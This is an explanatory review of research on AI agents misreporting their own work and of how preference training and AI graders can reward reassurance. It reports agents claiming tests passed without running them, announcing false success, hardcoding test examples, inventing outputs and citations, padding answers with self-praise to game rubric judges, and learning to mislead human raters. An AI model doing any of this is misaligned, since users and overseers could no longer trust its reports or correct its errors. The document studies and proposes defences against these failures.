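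Users also expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers reviewed its labels. Some of the dissatisfaction was probably with the broken software rather than the false report.

### Are false reports becoming more common?

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to something it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Yang and colleagues built their set of admitted problems from some of these episodes, so the two studies are not independent.

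Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of problems per user message fell, while the share of problems that involved misreporting rose. False reports could still have become less common. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share involving misreporting rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

A change in tools may also explain part of the rise in misreporting's share of problems. Misreporting made up 26.66% of the problems when developers ran agents from a command line and 20.36% when they used a code editor, and the command-line sessions came later on average. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but not by enough to rule out chance.

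False reports made up a larger share of the problems developers raised on the command line than in code editors, but developers raised fewer problems there, 0.051 per message compared with 0.132 in editors. Multiplying each rate by its share gives roughly 1.4 false reports per 100 messages on the command line and 2.7 in editors.

These figures count only the false reports that developers noticed and objected to. Command-line agents tend to do larger pieces of work between messages, so developers may miss more of what goes wrong. A falling rate of complaints could mean that agents report more accurately, or that developers check less closely.

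### Claims of success and admissions of failure

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to create or improve other AI agents. They compared 61 final reports with the agents' own records and found that nine (15%) claimed completion when the records contradicted it. They found no contradictions in reports that admitted partial failure.

If this holds more widely, users could save effort by checking reports of success first. But the study's design partly explains the result, because Wang and colleagues were looking for false claims of completion, and an agent that admits its work is incomplete makes fewer of those. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many of the 61 reports included an admission of failure. If only six did, all nine contradicted reports would fall among the other 55 by chance about 37% of the time. If half did, all nine would fall among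 the rest by chance less than once in 800 times.

The 15% is lower than the 37% in SWE-chat at least partly because Wang and colleagues used a narrower test. They counted only completion claims that the records contradicted. Yang and colleagues also counted other kinds of claims, as well as claims that the records did not establish.

The same study shows that a coding agent can truthfully report excellent test results for work that is nearly useless. While building a new agent, the coding agents could test it on two example cases. In eleven runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but these eleven averaged 9.9 on hidden cases that covered more of what the customer had asked for. One coding agent had written the two examples into the program.

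In a set of tasks that added features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 modified agents reported outcomes that their logs or data contradicted. One was supposed to produce documentation in five categories but left four of them empty on every hidden case, and still reported that its run was complete.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Developers can look for false claims in places that outsiders can't, such as training runs and the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The clearest concern was that the model sometimes gave confident answers that its reasoning did not support. In some cases it also told the user it had carried out validation steps that did not appear in its reasoning.

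In one example, the model was solving a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its reasoning, it guessed B because that seemed typical for this sort of puzzle. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent when the cube was folded, as if it had compared the options. Most such cases involved mathematics.

The review also found that the model sometimes invented program output, file contents or citations for work it had not done, as earlier Claude models had. At other times it submitted programs without running them. In one such case, its reasoning about a test was "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust." Anthropic doesn't say how often any of this happened.

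A model may behave differently in training than in use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5, along with some evaluations, it found seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of responses. This seems impossible to square with the 37% in SWE-chat, especially since Claude models wrote most of the responses there. But those were earlier Claude models, and the two figures measure different things:

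- Anthropic counted single responses, while Yang and colleagues counted whole work reports, which contain several claims each.
- Anthropic's figure covers only cases at least as serious as its published example, in which the model hid a calculation that didn't match its answer. Yang and colleagues included honest mistakes and small ones.
- An automated monitor had to pick Anthropic's cases out of ordinary traffic, while Yang and colleagues went through each sampled report looking for unsupported claims.

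The lower figure suggests that blatant deception about how an AI reached its answer is rare, assuming the monitor catches most of it. The higher figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe a work report, because an honest mistake can mislead them just as badly.

Other parts of the document suggest that unsupported claims were not so rare in practice. People who tried Opus 5 before release complained about overconfident claims, some based on invented data. Anthropic also used another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the assessment with internal records. According to its review, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later took them back, and Opus 5 could pass on claims from agents working under it without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the draft.

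In about 3,200 simulated test sessions, Claude Opus 5 misled users about as often as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, or less often. It was also much better at admitting bad or lazy work.

### How to compare a claim with a log

Suppose the agent that corrected the payroll script reports, "I ran the full test suite and every test passes." A person or program with access to the log could check this in five steps:

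1. **Extract the claim.** The sentence contains several claims: the agent ran tests, it ran all of them, and all of them passed. In context, it also implies that the tests covered the script as delivered.
2. **Find the matching action.** The log should contain a command that ran the tests, followed by its output. If a complete log has no such command, the claim is false. If part of the log is missing, the claim is unresolved.
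3. **Compare the scope.** The suite might contain 48 tests, of which the agent ran only the 12 for overtime.
4. **Compare the version.** The agent might have changed the rounding rule after running the tests, in which case they covered an older script.
5. **Compare the result.** The full output might include failures or skipped tests that don't appear in the last line.

A reviewer who stopped at the second step would catch an invented test run but accept most of the errors in Yang and colleagues' table. Checking only whether the task succeeded, as Laksh Advani did in a 2026 study of false success, would also miss some false claims, because an agent can finish a job and still misdescribe what it tested.

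Even a claim that passes all five steps can mislead if the test is weak. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it on, and a "flush" command is supposed to send it immediately. In Django, one version of this command did nothing. An agent added a flush after every piece of text the program wrote but didn't fix the command.

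Django's test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked only whether a flush had happened at any point. The agent's extra flushes were enough to pass the test, and the agent announced a fix, although the log showed only that the test had passed. Gao exposed the problem by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command. The agent's change had also broken some kinds of output that used to work.

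This result comes from one bug and a fairly small model, so it doesn't show how often tests mislead in this way. In another experiment, Gao gave two language models records of test runs and asked for a verdict and an account of the facts. All 122 usable verdicts were correct, but 16 answers misstated the facts and another 11 claimed more than the records supported. A reviewer who checked only the verdicts would have missed the errors in those 27 answers.

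### An automated detector

Few people have time to read a long log line by line, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the log, guided by the researchers' four categories of error. FaithDetector has no record of what happened after the report, so it can't use a user's later complaint as a clue. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same report and log and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

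| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims that it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

These percentages imply that FaithDetector caught 421 of the 484 unsupported claims and raised 42 false alarms. The simple question caught 289 and raised 78. In one case that only FaithDetector caught, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button instead.

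FaithDetector raised some false alarms because it was too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing some software had created a certain file, as that installation normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked that the file was there.

Accepting only the claims that FaithDetector did not flag would cut the share that were unsupported from about 20.5% to 3.3% (63 of 1,893). That is still above the 2.8% threshold in the payroll example, so a user in that situation should check even an unflagged claim if a false one would do as much damage as the payroll bug.

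The detector's alarms would also become less reliable if agents reported more accurately. If only 5% of claims were unsupported, and the detector's recall and rate of false alarms on true claims stayed the same, about 67% of its alarms would be correct, down from 91%.

The detector's real accuracy could be lower than these figures suggest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector. The categories and the test reports also both came from SWE-chat, so reports from other agents or from private companies may contain errors that the categories don't cover. Developers could use such a detector to penalise unsupported claims in training, but a model might then learn to evade it.

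### Receipts for tool calls

Comparing claims with a log works only if the log is complete and the agent can't alter it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the software running the agent produce a signed receipt every time the agent uses a tool. The receipt records which tool ran and when, coded fingerprints of its input and output, and basic facts from the output, such as the number of results. The signature depends on a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge a receipt.

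Suppose an assistant searches a user's email and reports five messages from Alice. A checking system looks up the receipt for the search, finds that it returned three messages, and flags the claim. The check takes less than 15 milliseconds per answer.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated scenarios, two-thirds of which contained a deliberate error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing.

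Real errors may be harder to catch than the ones Basu planted. Basu created false references by inserting an identification number that matched no receipt, which is what the system checks for. An assistant that writes "I checked your inbox" gives no number to look up. Models are supposed to tag each claim with its source, but they left out the tags in about 8% to 15% of answers. The system then treats every claim in those answers as unsupported, including any true ones.

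Receipts are best at exposing checks that never took place. They would not have helped with the pull request, because the 225 tests did run and would have had valid receipts. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the admitted problems in SWE-chat, and catching most of it means judging whether the right check was made as well as whether any was made.

### Repeating the check

Another approach is to inspect the work directly instead of relying on the agent's account. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did this on a platform they help run, where one agent announces to the others which faults it has fixed. For all ten announcements that described a specific code change, they looked for the change in the file the agent had named.

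They found six of the ten changes where the agent had said they would be. Lei and Lei conclude that such announcements can't be trusted without independent checks, but the four failures are less damning than they sound:

- For two, the matching code was in a different file.
- For one, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder that the search did not cover.
- For one, the code was present in the searched files, and the researchers could not reproduce their own reason for failing it.

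The study did not establish that any of the ten fixes was missing. With only ten claims, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%. Three claims failed a further test, which required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement. But an agent that truthfully announces a fix it has already made would fail this test.

Lei and Lei checked only whether code of the right kind was present, not whether it worked. Rerunning the tests would be more informative, and would still be useful if the original log were lost. But it requires the same version of the code and a similar setup. It also can't correct a badly designed test, since Django's test would have passed again.

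### When a chat answer comes with no log

Users of chat assistants usually can't see a full log, but many chat products show when the assistant has used the web or run code. If an assistant writes "I double-checked this against official guidance", users can look for signs of a search. If there are none, the assistant may have relied only on its own reasoning, or may not have checked at all. In the cube puzzle, the answer gave no sign that the model had guessed.

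Asking the assistant whether it really checked is of little use, because the reply is just another claim, like the one ChatGPT gave the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*.

Users can instead test the answer itself. When there are no receipts, Basu suggests opening every cited link, repeating calculations, looking for impossible dates or badly formed data, and comparing important facts with an independent source. Software can do some of this automatically. Basu's system caught 78.4% of invented web addresses by fetching the cited pages again.

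The payroll user could work out one case by hand. If the guidance requires time-and-a-half after 40 hours, someone who earns $20 an hour and works 45 hours should get 40 × $20 + 5 × $30 = $950. If the script gives $900, it left out the overtime premium, whatever the assistant claims to have tested. If it gives $950, the user has some evidence that the script applies the rule correctly, but still doesn't know whether the assistant checked anything.

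## Could training on human ratings select for reassurance?

Models may have learned to make some false claims from the ratings used to train them. Suppose a rater compares two versions of the payroll answer, and only one says "I ran the full test suite and every test passes." The rater may prefer that version simply because it is reassuring. Or the rater may skip a check because of that sentence and miss an error that would have lowered the answer's rating.

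Training on human ratings will favour reassurance on both right and wrong answers if raters like it. If reassurance also makes raters miss errors, that effect will favour it mainly on wrong answers, where it does the most harm.

### How a slight preference can grow

Suppose raters' liking for a reassurance phrase leads the reward model to score an answer 0.2 higher when it contains the phrase. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would then prefer the answer with the phrase to an otherwise equal one 55% of the time. A developer would need about 780 comparisons to detect this preference reliably.

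Training can turn it into a common habit. Developers typically adjust the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the original model, and β is the weight of this penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a phrase worth 0.2 by e^(0.2/β). The table shows what happens to a phrase that the original model uses in 5% of its answers.

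| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the phrase after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 74% |

If raters chose the answer with the phrase 60% of the time instead of 55%, a β of 0.1 would be enough for the phrase to appear in about 75% of answers.

This calculation assumes that the phrase adds exactly 0.2 to the reward on every question, and that answers with and without it are otherwise equally good. It also assumes that training reaches the best solution, which real training only approximates, and that the reward model never changes. New ratings could lower the phrase's reward if raters grew tired of it. The original model must also use the phrase sometimes, because this kind of training can only multiply the probability the model already gives it.

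Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general result. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with human ratings, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that training makes any behaviour more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among answers that show it than among those that don't. (They write β for the inverse of the weight used here.)

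Very high-scoring answers dominate that average when β is small, so strong training can make a phrase more common even if it lowers the average reward. Suppose all answers without the phrase score 0. Of the answers with it, 90% score −0.3 and 10% score 0.5, so they average −0.22. Training with β = 1 lowers the odds of the phrase by about 17%, but training with β = 0.1 raises them about fifteenfold.

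### How reassurance could win by hiding errors

Now suppose that raters don't care about the phrase but check less when they see it. When they compare a right answer with a wrong one, those who check always choose the right answer, and the rest choose at random. If 60% of raters check, the wrong answer wins 20% of comparisons. If adding "I ran the full test suite" to the wrong answer cuts checking to 40%, it wins 30%. The sentence therefore raises the wrong answer's score on the Bradley–Terry scale by about 0.54, even though no rater prefers answers that contain it.

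Adding the sentence to the right answer would have the opposite effect. Fewer raters would discover that the other answer was wrong, and the right answer would win 70% of the time instead of 80%. If the sentence were equally common on right and wrong answers, and the reward model couldn't tell the two apart, the gain and the loss would cancel out.

The effects of reassurance on ratings would not cancel out if raters approved or rejected one answer at a time. A right answer would pass whether or not anyone checked it, but a wrong answer would pass more often with a reassuring sentence, because fewer raters would check it. Thumbs-up buttons in chat products collect ratings of this kind.

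### Do raters like reassurance?

Zhou and colleagues compared language models from before and after preference training to find the source of their confident wording. They asked the models to include expressions of confidence in their answers. The earlier versions used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, while those trained on human preferences used more phrases expressing certainty.

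Zhou and colleagues then examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the preference datasets used to train it. They had the model score short responses to questions about national capitals. In the datasets, they counted how often each kind of wording appeared in the texts that raters had chosen and in those they had rejected.

| Wording | Average reward | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
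|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | | |
| Strengthener ("I'm certain") | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakener ("I'm not sure") | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Raters disliked hedges, but they did not favour expressions of certainty over plain statements. In direct comparisons, they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts that expressed certainty. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty.

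This is evidence against the idea that raters like to read "I'm certain". It also suggests why models trained on these ratings could still sound too sure. If a model has to state its confidence, the ratings penalise a strengthener less than a weakener. Otherwise they favour a plain statement, which players in the trivia game trusted almost as much as an expression of certainty.

Even a mild dislike of hedging could have a large effect. If "9% less often" means that raters choose 91 hedged answers for every 100 unhedged ones, hedging lowers the reward by about 0.09. With β = 0.1 and the same assumptions as before, training would cut the share of hedged answers from 20% to about 9%.

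The reward model's scores differ by much more than that. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 3.21 between plain statements and strengtheners means the plain version would win 96% of comparisons. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the reward model scored very short responses while the raters judged longer texts. But a reward model may well exaggerate the human preferences it is supposed to predict.

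### Newer reward models and a possible correction

That reward model is now old, but newer ones also give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it and four newer models, including the one then at the top of a standard leaderboard. They compared the scores for answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects, with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

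All five reward models tended to score wrong answers higher when those answers expressed no doubt, whereas a good reward model should score them lower. The models' accuracy at ranking a right answer above a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when only the right answer contained a hedge.

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the reward model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before computing a score. The correction has three steps:

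1. Collect the lists for pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge.
2. Subtract the average list for direct answers from the average for hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging.
3. Before scoring a new answer, replace h with h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p.

The correction reduced the penalty in all five models. Afterwards, the models tended to score direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly, and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

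A similar correction for stated confidence worked less consistently. Fein and colleagues adapted a test by Leng and colleagues, attaching a label of low, medium or high confidence to each right answer. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and the model's ability to pick out the right answer. At full strength (α = 1), the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35. Developers would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model.

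Fein and colleagues did not use the corrected scores to train an assistant, so it is unclear whether an assistant trained on them would hedge more, and whether it would hedge on the answers most likely to be wrong. They also did not compare plain answers with ones that said "I'm certain", so their results confirm the dislike of doubt but don't show a liking for reassurance.

### Do raters miss more errors in assertive answers?

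Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that factual errors have little effect on overall ratings. They had one group of raters mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and another group rate the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors, which take more effort to find, lowered it much less.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and collected ratings of 1,500 texts. They carefully checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates. Raters missed many factual errors, more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. Cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without such instructions, partly because they were shorter, but raters thought they contained more.

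Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Raters may like an assertive tone, or better answers may sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues could not tell which explains the link.

These results fit the idea that confident wording hides errors, but they don't show that raters checked less, because the researchers did not record what raters looked up. Raters may also have let their general impression of each text affect their judgement of the facts. To test raters' attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Raters marked these answers down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false. Liking an answer could therefore make raters miss its errors even if they put the same effort into checking it.

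The evidence that training made models more assertive is weaker, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when their answers had equal quality ratings. But the two models also differed in size and training, so RLHF may not explain the difference.

### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training.

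In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Wen and colleagues trained one version of this model using a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained another using a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models.

In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a given problem. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Because participants in a pilot study had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

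The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model wrote them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They could run the programs on tests of their own, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
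|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that judges approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training, but judges approved more of them. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there comes from wrong answers becoming more convincing.

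Less checking does not seem to explain the increase. Judges spent an average of 558 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 on those from the original, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. In the reading task, judges used the full three minutes for both models, but this is weaker evidence of equal effort because the time limit could have hidden a difference.

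After training, the same amount of checking caught fewer errors. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually look for first. One of its programs passed all the tests a judge had written but only 26.8% of the full set. These answers were code, so they misled judges without reassuring sentences.

The reading task is more relevant to reassurance phrases. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case, it presented made-up statistics as quotations, and the judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The judge accepted the quotations even though the passage was on screen. Invented quotations can discourage checking in the same way as attribution language, though Wen and colleagues did not measure how much of the increase came from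 such quotations.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a correct reward, based on the true answer or the full set of tests. The models became more accurate, and in a study using 160 of the questions, judges' approval of wrong answers rose much less. So the harm came mainly from rewarding answers that only looked right.

### How realistic was that training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages in the reading task so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so they could not check answers against them. The model in training therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

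Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason step by step. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance.

They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so judges might still have approved more wrong answers after the corrected training. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

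The judges missed more errors, so the experiment still shows that a model can get more reward by sounding right when the reward doesn't depend on the truth. The same may happen in real training when a question is too hard for raters to judge in the time they have. But the size of the increase in missed errors is a poor estimate of the effect when the reward model can recognise right answers.

### Feedback from people who can't see what happened

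Some raters have no way to catch a false claim. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3 on approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one task, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly if the model mentioned the error.

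With training, the assistant learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or acted as if it had never attempted the booking. Williams and colleagues then used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This could stop the false claims, but the assistant learned to discourage users from booking instead.

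In the experiment, a language model played the users and was set up to reward false claims, so the results don't show how often real users would do so. A real user would be angry to reach the airport without a ticket, but a thumbs-up at the end of the chat comes before the trip, and training counts it as a success.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of features, which may show that the cheapest product has the feature, show that it doesn't, or omit this information. The researchers counted how often the assistant said the cheapest product had the feature.

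| What the table told the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained assistant usually made a positive claim when it had no information. Confident statements without evidence became 55.6% more frequent in the shop, and more answers received the top satisfaction rating. Such statements increased by only about 9.4% in a broader set of tasks and 4.2% on political questions, so most of the effect was specific to the kind of task the model was trained on.

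An AI judge labelled the answers and usually matched the majority of people, though people often disagreed with one another about the same labels. The training ratings also came from an AI, a larger Llama model that played the customers comparing the answers (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *RLHS*). The result therefore shows what training on immediate satisfaction can do, but not how strongly real customers would reward unsupported claims.

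*RLHS* also tests a remedy in which the simulated customer decides what to buy and learns whether the product met their needs before rating the assistant. With these later ratings, satisfaction and customers' actual results both improved during training, whereas with ratings collected right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but results got worse. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two products had 8K screens, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

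This fits the weight-guessing experiments, in which confident advisers had the most influence when people got no feedback. But developers can't always wait for an outcome, and *RLHS* avoids the wait only by simulating the outcome.

Training on reactions from real users can also have unexpected effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of models trained to earn more "Love" reactions in a chat product. A less strongly trained version received 9.7% more of these reactions than the standard model. The most strongly trained version received 28% more, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

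### Could ratings reward claims of checking?

None of these studies compared the same answer with and without a claim of checking, such as "I ran the tests". They tested expressions of certainty, hedges, assertive tone and unsupported claims in general. The closest evidence is the false booking confirmations, but there the assistant claimed that a task had succeeded, not that it had checked its work. Developers could fill this gap with little effort by using existing reward models to score right and wrong answers with and without such a claim.

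Even careful raters could teach a model to make false claims of checking. Suppose that every report of running tests in the training data is true. Because testing helps, 90% of the answers with such reports are right, compared with 70% of the others. Raters ignore these reports, never miss an error, and choose at random between equally good answers.

An answer that reports tests will then beat one that doesn't in 60% of comparisons. In 27% of pairs, only the answer that reports tests is right, and in 7% only the other one is. The remaining 66% are ties, which split evenly. If the reward model can't detect whether an answer is right, it will learn to add about 0.4 to the score of an answer that reports tests, because the report predicts which answer raters choose.

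A model in training can earn that 0.4 by running the tests or just saying it ran them. Saying so takes less work, and the reward model gives the same score either way unless it can see the test log.

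## Do AI graders reward reassurance too?

In many training set-ups, an AI grader gets only the answer and a list of criteria, though it could open the test log if developers supplied it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that AI graders are now standard in evaluation, and that most research on them looks at how they judge quality. Checking whether a long report's statements are supported is a different task, because the grader has to inspect the files behind them.

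The list of criteria is called a rubric. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) ÷ (total of the positive weights)

where faults carry negative weights. Suppose a rubric for the payroll answer gives 6 points for a correct overtime rule and 4 for testing the script. An assistant that writes "every test passes" without running any tests gains 0.4 if the grader takes its word for it.

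### Training that produced self-praise

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) report an early case in *SALMON*. They trained a reward model on an AI's preferences and gave it written principles for scoring answers. When they used it to train an assistant built on Llama 2, the assistant often praised its own answers, which disrupted the scoring. It also gave general advice instead of solutions and added lessons nobody had asked for.

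Sun and colleagues wrote an extra principle against each habit and gave these to the reward model during training. They didn't have to retrain the reward model, because it had already learned to apply prohibitions as well as goals. They call the new principles "markedly effective", but don't report how often the assistant praised itself before or after they were added.

A similar pattern appeared in a model that simulates computer systems. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained the model to predict what a system would return after an action, such as the text a terminal shows after a command. An AI judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the reward was five times the average score. The model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This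 raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate. The team doesn't report the size of the increase.

These assurances could also mislead other models. An agent practising in the simulator would read them as confirmation from the system that its action had worked.

The team made three changes:

- Programs checked some predictions for correctness, and their scores counted towards the reward in a ratio of one to nine with the judge's.
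- The judge marked content with only one right value by exact match, so praise there earned nothing.
- Software passed only the predicted output to the judge, without the model's reasoning.

The first change alone may not have been enough. If the ratio is a weighting, a wrong prediction that fails the program's check loses 2.5 of the 25 available points. An assurance that raised all five of the judge's scores by one point would add 4.5 points, more than offsetting that loss.

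Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, measured how far self-praise can inflate scores. They first trained one of their models to imitate a larger model's answers to science questions. The larger model had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. They then trained the smaller model on scores from an AI judge. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers mentioned the rubric or described their own correctness, structure or length.

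One task required a derivation in statistical physics. The model described the derivation instead of giving it, claimed the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response a perfect score of 1.000. A differently trained model that wrote out the formulas got 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for bare claims of correctness or compliance. The average over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only the flagged answers were regraded, so their scores must have fallen by about 0.57 on average. The judge could discount these claims when instructed to, but had not done so without the instructions.

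The differently trained model wrote its own answers instead of copying whole answers from the larger one. At each point, it learned from the larger model which word was likely to come next. After the same number of steps, only 1.7% of its answers were flagged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the imitated answers contained some claims of compliance alongside real content, and that training on the judge's scores then made these claims more common. This fits the mathematics of preference training, which multiplies the probability of phrases a model already uses.

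Models can be slow to start praising their own answers, even when self-praise is rewarded. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained self-praise. In training on instruction following, the model began to exploit this bonus at around step 478, compared with step 116 for a bonus on particular words. Self-praise was initially more common in answers that failed the task, which may have delayed its spread.

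The model's score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7 by the end. The same training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. The experiment shows what happens when a grader rewards self-praise, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary graders do. It also suggests that a developer who watched only the first few hundred steps could miss the problem.

### When agents falsely announce success

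Graders also judge agents that haven't been trained to please them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent reports that a task is complete when the system's records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Its software compares the final state of the database with the state that the task required. Out of 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted these by searching the agent's last message for set phrases:

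- If the message contained wording such as "successfully" or "has been", and no admission of failure, the run was a false success (616 runs).
- If it contained only wording such as "I cannot" or "unable to process", the run was an honest failure (753 runs).
- If it contained both or neither, the run was ambiguous (361 runs).

A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 that left out ambiguous runs.

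A second set of data came from AppWorld, which gives coding agents tasks in apps for email, shopping and payments. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani didn't need to search for phrases and compared these records with the results of automated tests. Advani analyzed only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure, and left out runs with no record.

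| Setting | Failed runs | Share that were false successes |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld, runs with a recorded outcome | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These are shares of failures, so they overstate how often a user would encounter a false success. In tau2-bench, false successes made up about 6% of all runs. The AppWorld agents, which ran on old models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were much less reliable. Advani's counts imply that about 71% of their "success" records were false.

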